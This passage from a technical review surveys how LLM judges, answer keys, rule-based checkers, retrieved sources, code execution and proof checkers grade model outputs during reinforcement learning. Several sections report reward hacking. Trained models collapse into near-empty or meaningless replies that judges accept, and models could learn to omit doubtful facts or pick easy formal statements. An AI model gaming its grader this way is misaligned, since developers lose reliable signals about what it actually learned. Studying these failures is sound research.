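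But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training also improved the answers themselves, by a net of about five per hundred questions answered. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They trained the same two models, plus one from the OLMo family, on up to 10,000 factual questions with no option to abstain. A 72-billion-parameter judge checked whether each answer was correct. They removed test questions that asked for the same facts as the training questions.

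Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by about ten points on average across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. On Natural Questions, Llama went from 30% to 46% and Qwen2.5 from 21% to 34%, while a majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained model gained little. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could already produce most of the answers that training made more likely, so the models had not learned new facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that training on rare facts let the model recall common facts that it could not state before.

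The amount of training probably explains much of the difference. Yue and Vance used 750 questions per run and a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. Without that penalty, between 22% and 94% of the model's answers to new questions changed, though not always for the better. They found that the model's knowledge stays the same, but acknowledge that this applies only to their way of training.

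Yang and colleagues also found that the most useful training questions were those that a majority vote among the model's own answers could not have graded correctly. They selected questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples from the untrained model, so the vote would have rewarded a wrong answer or "I don't know". These questions made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The right answer occasionally turned up during training, and the grader marked it correct.

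The evidence suggests that a grader may need little knowledge to teach a model when to abstain, but that to make the model better at recalling facts, the grader has to recognise right answers that the model rarely gives.

### Reasoning tasks and long answers

In mathematics, a reward based on the model's own vote can be close to an answer key at each step of training and still give a worse final result. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how each reward would change a model's weights. Averaged over many problems, the two rewards pushed the weights in almost the same direction, because wrong votes on different problems pushed in unrelated directions and cancelled out.

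Errors that followed a common rule did not cancel out. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share by answer length reduced the agreement with the answer key to a cosine of 0.29, where 1 means the same direction, and at 30% the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The 12 rejected capitals may have done so much damage for a similar reason, because they all pushed the model towards refusing the same kind of question.

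After 20 steps, training on the majority vote had raised the accuracy of the model's single answers on MATH-500 by 24 points, almost as much as training on the answer key (26 points). But the accuracy of its majority answer rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on the answer key. Training on the vote had mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently.

Stronger models can rely more on their own votes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on its own votes raised its mathematics score by 1.5 points, while using a consensus of other models raised it by 4.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, either reward raised the score by about 9 points.

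Wrong votes become more harmful as training continues. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), removing them prevented the usual collapse of majority-vote training, but this requires knowing which votes are wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to changes that affect every problem at once, because such changes increase reward across the whole training set.

Long answers pose a more basic difficulty, because two reports on the same subject rarely match. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks offer no suitable way to count votes. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) instead rewarded responses that a second model found probable. The trained models beat their starting versions in 52.5 to 71.4% of comparisons, but another language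 model chose the winners, so this is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

For long-form answers, the method closest to using the model's own vote as a reward is probably the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It rewards a model for staying within what it knew before training, but that knowledge still has to be verified beforehand.

Models can also abstain within a long answer by leaving things out. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models learned to avoid false statements by giving less information unless the reward was adjusted to prevent it. A judge that rates a category of facts as doubtful might therefore train a model to omit them, which would be harder to notice than "I don't know".

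No experiment here tested that possibility. Yue and Vance tried to extend their study to open-ended requests that a model could answer or refuse, but they did not train any models on the task because the judges' mistaken rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

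## Whether an answer key solves the problem

A judge with a correct reference answer only has to check whether the response agrees with it, so it can grade a question about the capital of South Vietnam even if it couldn't answer the question itself. This is why human-written references helped the judges so much in *No Free Labels*.

Comparing an answer with the key still takes some knowledge. If the key lists "Saigon" and the trained model answers "Ho Chi Minh City", the judge must know that these are two names for the same city. The key also has to be right and complete, and the judge has to follow it.

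### Whether judges follow the key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference even when it is false. They took questions from NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time), and replaced each question's reference with a different answer. Thirteen judges then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The correct verdict depended only on the reference in the prompt, so a judge that just compared each answer with that reference would do equally well with the original or the replacement.

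Some replacements were plausible, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what makes up Iceland. Others were random answers of the same type, so the actor Bing Russell might be listed as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The table shows the results for SciQ with random replacements. The last three columns measure the verdicts against the swapped key.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Matching answers accepted | Contradicting answers accepted | Discrimination |
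|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 77% | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% | 0.91 |

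GPT-4o rejected about 85% of the answers whether or not they matched the swapped key. In GRPO, most groups would then get identical rewards and the model would learn little. Qwen2.5-72B would do more harm, because it accepted answers that contradicted the key more often than answers that matched it. Training on its verdicts would teach the model the judge's own answers, even where the key contradicts them.

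Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges' own knowledge caused the drop. They took the questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. On NQ-Open, the drop almost vanished. The judges could evidently follow the grading instructions with a swapped key, as long as the key matched their own answers.

Larger models were not reliably better. With random replacements on SciQ, accuracy was 57.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 45.7% for the 32B version and 35.1% for the 72B version. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its accuracy drop on SciQ only from 48.7 to 34.1 points, and asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

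Lee and colleagues' results vary too much between judges to support their conclusion that the failure is a fundamental limitation of current judges. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason seems to help, whereas asking GPT-4o to reason did not, but the training did little for the 4-billion-parameter model on SciQ. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so many current judges may follow an answer key at least as well as it does.

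### What this means for a correct key

A developer most needs a reference answer when the judge's belief is wrong or outdated, but a correct reference then contradicts that belief. If a judge is confident that the capital was Hue, it might reject "Saigon" even when the reference answer is "Saigon".

The collapse on SciQ probably overstates this danger, because the random references were often absurd and the judges' beliefs were usually right. GPT-4o fell to 77.1% with plausible replacements, compared with 49.8% with random ones. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges hold weaker beliefs about them.

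The test with the judges' own answers is also reassuring. On those questions, the original reference contradicted the judge, yet the judges graded about as accurately with that reference as with their own answer. Some of these disagreements were mild, however. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the key had "separationism". A judge that firmly holds a false belief could still grade wrongly, and the study did not isolate such cases.

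### Right answers that the key rejects

Many developers have a program compare the answer with the key, so that a language model's beliefs about the subject can't affect the grade. But the program often rejects answers that mean the same thing as the key in different words.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models compared each answer with the reference, and both judged 38.5% to be right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were right. The checker most often rejected right answers because of words in the answer or the key, differences in formatting, or differences in notation.

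Such rejections do the most harm early in training. The checker found no right answer among the trained model's eight attempts on about half of the questions, while the language models found none on 35%. On the other questions in the checker's half, about 15% of the total, the trained model had found the right answer but got no reward for it.

Rule-based checkers reject more right answers as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which are harder to match by rule. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on the hardest of four mathematics sets they accepted only 78% of right answers. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47%.

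Both studies fixed this by adding a second check. A program accepts the answers it can match, and a small language model compares only the rejected ones with the key. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do this. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7% on a set of problems with hard-to-match answers when it was trained with both checks, compared with 58.6% when it was trained with the program alone. On three ordinary mathematics tests, the two versions scored within about a point of each other. Xu and colleagues also chose training questions on which the program had rejected correct answers, so a typical training set would probably produce a smaller gain.

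Huang, Zeng and colleagues used an ordinary reasoning model of the same size as the second check. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also reports that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

A second check cannot help if the answer key omits a valid answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 2026) had people look up the facts behind answers to open-ended questions and found that exact matching had rejected 42% of the right answers. A language model that saw the reference answers did far better, making 71 errors on 624 answers, but 66 of those errors were rejections of right answers, mostly because the reference answers were incomplete.

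In another collection of answers, they estimate that about 30% of those the dataset marks wrong are factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks right are factually incorrect. A match with the key is therefore much more reliable than a mismatch. Their own grader accepts an answer that matches the key and looks for outside evidence only when an answer doesn't match.

The same imbalance appears in law. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. The published shares imply that the judge accepted 85% of the answers that human raters called correct and about 3% of the others, a discrimination of 0.82. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

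A discrimination of 0.82 is far better than most reference-free judges achieve, but wrongful rejections can still affect what a model learns. In some of Yue and Vance's runs, Qwen2.5 learned to refuse every question because the NQ-open key was incomplete and correct answers were marked wrong.

### Wrong entries in the key

Some reference answers are false, either from the start or because the facts have changed. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a false answer is reinforced only if the model being trained can produce it.

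In the first example, the model answered Saigon twice, Hue three times and Da Nang three times. If the key wrongly lists "Phnom Penh", every answer earns 0 and GRPO changes nothing, so the question is wasted but the model learns nothing false. If the key wrongly lists "Hue", the three Hue answers each get an advantage of +1.29, while the correct Saigon answers and the Da Nang answers each get −0.77. An error in the key therefore does the most damage when the model already makes the same mistake, which is a particular risk when a similar model wrote the key.

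*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested this kind of error by replacing correct answers in the key with the trained model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key corrupted, most models did nearly as well on new problems as they did with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. On graph problems, both Qwen and Llama got worse at 50%. When Llama trained on mathematics, its training reward was almost the same at every level of corruption, which suggests it was learning the wrong answers along with the right ones.

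*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is more pessimistic. It found no safe share of wrong answers in the key, and performance fell measurably when 20 to 30% were wrong. When half were wrong, training methods designed to cope with errors still gave results 3.1 to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO with a clean key.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a small loss can be measurable and still leave performance close to the clean result. Neither result concerns factual recall. For factual questions, a wrong entry in the answer key would probably do most of its damage to the model's answer to that question, as wrongly accepted answers did in Yue and Vance's experiments, unless many entries were wrong in the same way.

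### Answers with nothing in them

A judge can also be exploited even when it has a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept replies with almost no content, even with the correct answer in the prompt. They noticed this when a training run collapsed into very short replies that a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding. Some judges accepted such replies more than half the time, though the strongest commercial models they tested rarely did.

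They fixed this by training new judges. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. These judges accepted almost no empty replies and still agreed closely with people on normal ones (a kappa of 0.90). Leaving the question out of the prompt also helped substantially, perhaps because the judge then has little to do except compare the reply with the answer key.

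Training a judge on ordinary graded answers may not be enough. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained their small second checker this way, and the share it accepted of the correct answers that the program had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model being trained began giving meaningless replies that the improved checker accepted. At its best, the model scored only 0.6 points higher than with the program alone, whereas adding the untrained checker had raised the score by 2.3 points. A different checker, which gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning, stayed accurate throughout its run. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading reply more chances to influence the verdict.

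### Using the reference without a judge

A developer can also drop the comparison and reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for answers that no program can easily check. The model being trained writes its reasoning, and the training program then measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

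Let x be the question, c a piece of reasoning and a* the reference. The aim is to raise the total probability of a*, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. This is hard to optimise directly, so the method raises a quantity that can never exceed it:

log P(a* | x) ≥ average over c of log P(a* | x, c)

Suppose the model writes two pieces of reasoning about South Vietnam. It gives "Saigon" a probability of 0.8 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.22 and −2.30, so training favors the first. The average of the logarithms is −1.26, while the logarithm of the average probability, 0.45, is −0.80. A second version of the method averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which is closer to the real aim, and it worked better in practice.

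The method also trains the model directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning. In principle, it can therefore teach an answer that the model never gives by itself, which GRPO cannot do. This also makes a wrong key more dangerous, because the model could learn "Phnom Penh" even if it never gave that answer before. Tang and colleagues warn that this direct training can lead the model to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning, and they gave it very little weight on short answers.

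On mathematics problems with short answers, the method did as well as reinforcement learning with a program checking the answers. On a set where the program could not verify at least 40% of the answers, the method did slightly better on a lenient measure that included a language model's verdicts, but improved more slowly on the program's measure. Combining the two rewards did about as well as the better one on each measure.

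Matching works better when a good checker exists, because the checker can accept every equivalent form of an answer. The probability method raises the probability of one exact wording, so an answer key that says "Saigon" does not make "Ho Chi Minh City" more probable. This matters even more for proofs, which can take many valid forms. The method made the reference proofs more probable than ordinary training did, but the researchers did not test whether the model's own proofs were correct.

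### References for open-ended answers

A judge can use a good example as a standard for grading an essay or a piece of advice, even though neither has a single right answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 judges choose the better of two responses, with GPT-4o's response as the reference. Adding the reference to a standard prompt raised agreement with people only from 72.3% to 74.0%. Agreement reached 79.1% with a prompt that explained how to use the reference, including for checking facts. When the judges wrote their own references, agreement was 73.3%.

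The researchers then used references in training. They first taught two models to imitate responses written by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. After that, each model graded its own new responses, with or without DeepSeek-V3's response as a reference, and trained on the resulting preferences. The table shows scores on two tests in which a language model compares each model's responses with GPT-4's.

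| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own grades, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own grades, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The reference answer raised every score by 2.3 to 5.6 points, but most of the gain over imitation came from self-grading without it. The reference helped most clearly in coding and mathematics. Language models also did the final scoring, so these results are better evidence of general quality than of factual accuracy.

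A developer can also turn the reference answer into simpler checks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extracts key points from the reference and rewards a response for containing them, using small programs to check length and format. Training then relies less on a judge, but a response can mention every key point and still say something false about each.

### Who writes the key

Shi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to write 60,000 reference answers for about $40. The professionals in *No Free Labels* took about an hour per answer, a rate at which one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to write 60,000.

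When a model writes the reference answers, the knowledge has to come from that model instead of the judge. This is an improvement if the writing model is stronger than the judge. A developer can also check a reference once and then use it to grade every answer to that question. The model being trained cannot influence a reference fixed before training, although it can influence a judge. But if the writing model gets a fact wrong, such as the capital of South Vietnam, the judge will grade answers against that mistake, as happened with some of GPT-4's references for MT-Bench.

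Shi and colleagues also tried references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. With these, Llama's final AlpacaEval score was 44.4 instead of 73.1, mostly because imitating weaker responses left Llama with a worse starting point. Seeing the reference while grading still raised scores by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

Answer keys can also come from existing material, such as published solutions to competition problems or the official answers in *Beyond Case Law*. This material covers questions that somebody has already answered, and it needs updating when the facts change. A judge most needs a key for questions that no available model answers reliably and whose answers aren't in any document, and a developer still has to pay experts to answer those.

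## Whether sources and tools can supply the missing knowledge

An answer key only works if someone has found the answers before training starts. Without one, a developer can let the judge gather evidence while it grades, for example by searching medical texts or running a program. The judge then needs to know less about the subject, but it can still make mistakes when finding or using the evidence.

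| What settles the verdict | Example | What the judge must still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | a clinical guideline on the disease in question | finding the relevant passage and reading it correctly |
| A knowledge graph (a database of linked items) | a similar problem, linked to its known mistakes | matching the new case to the stored one |
| Executed code | a program that redoes a calculation | writing a program that tests the right thing |
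| The state of an environment | a calendar that should contain a new entry | looking in the right place |
| A proof checker | a program that verifies every inference in a formal proof | nothing, if the formal statement is the intended one |

### Grading medical reasoning against sources

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built a process reward model for medical exam questions. It is based on Llama 3.1 8B and grades each step of a solution with medical texts in its prompt. The system works in four stages:

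1. **Search.** A program uses the question and a solution as a search query. It takes 100 documents from each of four collections (clinical guidelines, a medical reference work, textbooks and texts on rare diseases) and ranks them. The best 32 go into the prompt in order until they fill about 3,000 tokens.
2. **Labelling.** Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model, reads the documents, the question, the correct answer and a solution, then marks each step 1 or 0. Labelling solutions to about 11,700 questions cost roughly $20.
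3. **Training.** The smaller model learns to predict these labels from the same material, but without the correct answer.
4. **Scoring.** The trained grader gives each step a probability of being correct. The score of the whole solution is the lowest of these, so steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 give a score of 0.20.

The grader does not need an answer key when it is in use, but it was trained on labels that Gemini produced with one. Under the labelling prompt, Gemini had to mark an explanation 0 if it did not match the correct answer, so the labels reflect both the documents and the key.

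Searching is also easier in training than in use, because the training query contains a correct solution. The query in use contains a randomly chosen solution, which may be wrong and bring up misleading pages. For example, a query that wrongly names Hue as the capital of South Vietnam could return pages about the period when Hue was a capital.

### What the documents added

Yun and colleagues tested the grader by having Llama 3.1 8B write 64 solutions to each question and using its scores to choose a final answer. The table shows accuracy on MedQA (questions from the American medical licensing exam), on MedMCQA (questions from Indian entrance exams, which depend more on recall), and on average across seven tests. The conventional grader was trained on labels showing how often solutions that continue from a given step reach the correct answer.

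| How the answer is chosen | MedQA | MedMCQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 70.9 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 74.9 | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Highest score from a conventional step grader | 72.2 | 64.4 | 69.0 |
| Highest score from the grader with documents | 77.0 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| Vote weighted by the grader with documents | 78.2 | 66.4 | 72.7 |

Majority voting, which needs no grader, produced two thirds of the average gain over a single solution. The weighted vote added another 2.6 points. On MedMCQA, choosing the highest-scoring solution did no better than the majority vote. Yun and colleagues report larger gains on complex clinical cases than on knowledge-heavy questions, which is surprising if the documents helped mainly by supplying missing facts.

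A version of the grader trained without documents also beat the conventional graders. Adding documents improved accuracy further, but the paper plots that gain without stating its size. Much of the advantage over conventional graders may therefore come from better labels rather than from the documents.

The grades did not clearly improve the model that wrote the solutions. Yun and colleagues trained Llama to imitate its own highest-scoring solutions, and the average accuracy of its single answers fell from 64.8% to 62.9%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original (70.8% against 70.0%), and the gap was about the same when the grader weighted the votes. Because the training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, these results are only indirect evidence about the grades as a reward.

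None of these results gives the grader's false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that it accepts. A grader can choose well among 64 solutions even if it scores most of them too high, because only the order of the scores matters. Yun and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with medical experts' verdicts on 180 steps. On hard questions, the correlation was 0.71, compared with about 0.3 for conventional labels. But Gemini had access to the correct answers when it made its labels, which the grader does not have in use.

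*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the released grader on 6,500 medical solutions with inserted errors, which physicians had reviewed. The grader caught 83.8% of the wrong steps, so its false-positive rate was about 0.16. But the published scores imply that it accepted only about 40% of the right steps, which gives a discrimination of roughly 0.24. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 reached about 0.53 with only a prompt.

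In the same test, QwQ-32B caught 86% of the wrong steps but accepted only 16% of the right ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. The result for Yun and colleagues' grader is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues define the task as grading a question and a chain of reasoning, so the grader may have run without the documents it was trained to use.

### One medical claim under three conditions

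In one of Yun and colleagues' examples, a fetus has a blocked urethra. The trained model wrote that this causes too much amniotic fluid, but it causes too little, because the fetus cannot pass urine normally. The retrieved document contained this fact, and the grader's score dropped sharply at the incorrect step. A conventional grader without the document gave the step a fairly high score.

Suppose a judge has to grade both the wrong claim and the right one. The errors it can make depend on what it has in front of it:

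| What the judge has | "It causes too much fluid" (wrong) | "It causes too little fluid" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Only its memory | accepts, if it vaguely associates fetal malformations with excess fluid | rejects, for the same reason |
| A guideline on blocked urethras | accepts only if it misreads or overrides the text | rejects only if it misreads or overrides the text |
| A passage on blocked intestines, which do cause excess fluid | may accept, because the passage seems to support the claim | may reject, because the passage seems to contradict the claim |

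A judge that is given the guideline does not need to recall the fact, although some judges give verdicts that contradict the supplied text, as they did with answer keys. An irrelevant passage can be worse than none, because it can seem to justify a wrong verdict.

When the search finds nothing useful, the judge can fall back on its memory or reject every unsupported claim. Suppose the search succeeds for 70% of claims, and the judge then accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that the judge accepts 90% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones when it relies on memory.

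| When the search fails, the judge | TPR | FPR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses its memory | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| rejects the claim | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

Either policy could do harm in training. If the judge relies on memory, 72% of the wrong claims it accepts are ones the search did not cover, so the trained model could earn more reward by making claims that are hard to look up. If the judge rejects every unsupported claim, it will reject many right answers on subjects with few sources, such as rare diseases. Yue and Vance's models stopped answering questions about former states' capitals after a few such rejections, and a medical model might likewise learn to avoid questions about rare diseases.

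### Whether the labels measure agreement with the sources

A grader can have documents in its prompt without having learned to check claims against them. In *ReARTeR*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to score each step taken by a model that alternates between searching and reasoning. To label a step, they had the model finish the solution several times from that point, and they counted the step as good if more than half of the attempts reached the known correct answer.

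These labels measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer. If a step names Hue as the capital of South Vietnam, but the model then finds a page naming Saigon and corrects itself in six of eight attempts, the false step still gets a good label. A grader trained on these labels may therefore accept false claims that usually do no harm. True steps also get bad labels when the rest of the question is too hard for the model.

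Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, instead had QwQ-32B label each step for sound logic and for support in the retrieved documents. It labelled 31,728 solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter grader learned to write a short explanation and a verdict for each step. They used this grader to train a 7-billion-parameter model. At each point in a solution, the program compared several possible next steps by

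value = average quality of the answers reached from the step + α × the grader's verdict

Here the verdict is 1 or 0, and α sets its weight. The program scored final answers against an answer key, and the model learned to prefer steps with a higher value.

The trained model gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time on average across five question-answering tests, compared with 32.7% when Kim and colleagues left out the step grader. Both versions searched the same documents, so the 1.8-point difference measures what the step grades added to the answer key, but not how well a judge with documents would do without a key.

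Kim and colleagues also used several graders to choose among up to 128 solutions per question. Two graders that had not learned to check sources made worse choices as the number of solutions grew, and often did worse than a majority vote. With more solutions, they were more likely to come across a false answer that seemed logical. Kim and colleagues' own grader did not get worse, but on two of the three tests, when it picked a single solution, it did only as well as the vote. It had also trained on the same kind of question as the tests, which may explain part of its advantage.

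In a check of 500 training labels, Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts largely agreed with the labels (kappa = 0.61). But a language model had also produced the labels, so the two models could share the same mistakes.

Developers can also reward a model for staying faithful to its sources. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) criticises earlier medical graders for not doing this, and trains a model to support every claim in its explanation with retrieved evidence. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes less medical knowledge than deciding whether the claim is true. But an explanation can be faithful to an outdated guideline and still be wrong. *FaithMed* (2026) therefore also rewards a model for appraising the evidence it finds and applying it to the patient. This improved two small models on seven medical tests. However, judging these appraisals takes some medical knowledge.

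### Retrieval from a knowledge graph

Ordinary retrieval returns passages of text, which may not show how one step of a solution depends on another. In *Graph-Augmented Reasoning*, Wu, Jing and colleagues (2025) built a graph from about 10,000 worked mathematics solutions whose steps people had rated. The graph links each problem to correct procedures, common errors and related knowledge. To grade a new step, the system finds a similar step in the graph, and a language model turns the linked material into advice. The score is the probability that the same model then answers "Yes" to "Is this step correct (Yes/No)?"

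With eight solutions per problem and a majority vote, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9% to 53.0%. Accuracy fell slightly for the two smallest models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The graph also guided the model that wrote the solutions, so these results are little evidence of how much the graph improved the grading. Wu and colleagues did not use the scores to train a model.

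### Searching the web

A fixed collection of documents covers only what its makers included. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges access to web search. Their system splits a long answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, searches the web for it and decides whether the results support it. The judge then sees these findings and chooses the better of two answers. In the test, a model wrote both answers, and the researchers inserted factual errors into one.

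With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a fuller prompt, which also had GPT-4o write its own answer for comparison, it was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. The fuller prompt alone produced most of the improvement that search gave the simple prompt, so GPT-4o must have known many of the facts already.

This test provides little evidence about facts the judge does not know. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same developer as the judge, wrote the original answers, so it could already produce the facts in them. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model interprets the search results itself, with no separate check on the web pages. If a page repeats a common misconception, the judge may count that page as support.

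### Running code while grading

Code is useful when the answer contains everything needed to check it. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. A judge without tools counted 23 Os in the first letter and 20 in the second, and chose the second. A judge that wrote a short program counted 58 and 60, found that the second letter contained lower-case text, and correctly chose the first.

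The researchers trained their judge by reinforcement learning on 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. The judge could run up to three programs before giving its verdict, and it earned full reward only if it chose correctly, followed the required format and wrote code that ran without errors. The table shows how often judges based on Qwen3-8B chose the better of two answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

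| Judge | Mathematics (MATH) | Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 80.2 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Code, without training | 85.2 | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| Code, after training | 94.0 | 80.8 | 58.5 |

Access to code helped little on average until the judge learned to use it. Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code, and it did worse on reasoning and on checkable instructions, so the gains did not come from the extra training alone.

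The 8B judge hardly improved on science questions, where a program cannot supply a missing fact. A 4B judge improved from 35.0% to 61.7% on these questions, but it started well below chance, so it may have had some other problem at first, such as giving unusable verdicts.

The difference between calculation and knowledge is clearer on a test with several answers to choose from. The trained 8B judge scored 84.1% on mathematics, ahead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%, but only 64.8% on factual questions, where Claude scored 82.7%. Running code let the small judge make up for weaker calculation, but not for knowing fewer facts.

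Xu and colleagues used the judge to choose among other models' answers, and it beat a majority vote. They left training other models with it to future work, so it is unclear whether a trained model would learn to exploit the judge. A program's result is reliable only for the test the judge wrote, and a model could pass that test while failing at the actual task.

### Inspecting the result of an action

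When a model operates a computer, the log of its clicks and keystrokes may not show whether the task succeeded. If the model tried to add a meeting to a calendar, the best check is to open the calendar. *ProRe* (2025) describes a judge that works this way. A general language model sets checking tasks, separate agents carry them out in the live system, and the general model compares their findings with the original request.

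This method made rewards 4.0% more accurate on desktop tasks and 6.5% more accurate on web tasks. When models used it to choose among several attempts, their success rate rose by up to 22.4%. The first two figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show how many failed tasks the judge still accepts.

The judge needs little knowledge of the subject if the task leaves a visible result, but it has to inspect the right part of the system. Even then, inspecting the system doesn't always show whether an answer is correct. If the task was to email someone the capital of South Vietnam, the judge can see in the outbox that the model sent "Hue", but nothing there shows that the correct answer was Saigon.

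### Proof checkers

A proof checker's verdict does not depend on what the judge knows. Programs such as Lean take a statement and a proof written in a formal language and check that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so a confident tone has no effect on the result. Unless the software has a bug, a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement.

The reward can still be wrong if the formal statement differs from the question the developer meant to ask. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

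xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

for any whole number n above 2. If the formal version leaves out the word "positive", it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model that has to prove or refute it could then earn full reward with a one-line refutation that has nothing to do with the real theorem. If the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and a trivial proof earns full reward.

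Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. If a language model does this, its knowledge of the subject matters again, although the task is smaller than grading every proof. A person can instead check each statement once before training, as with a reference answer. But if the model being trained writes its own formal statements, it could earn reward by choosing ones that are easy to prove.

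Proof checkers also can't help with most factual questions. No axiom of mathematics implies that Saigon was the capital of South Vietnam. A checker could accept that claim only if someone had already entered it as an assumption, which amounts to writing an answer key.

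## Whether written criteria or training can make a better judge

A judge can gather evidence while it grades by searching or running code. A developer can also prepare it in advance by writing down what a good answer must contain or by training it on graded examples. Written criteria put an expert's knowledge into the judge's instructions. Training changes the judge's weights, but it is less clear whether this adds knowledge or only helps the judge use what it already has.

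### Moving knowledge into the instructions

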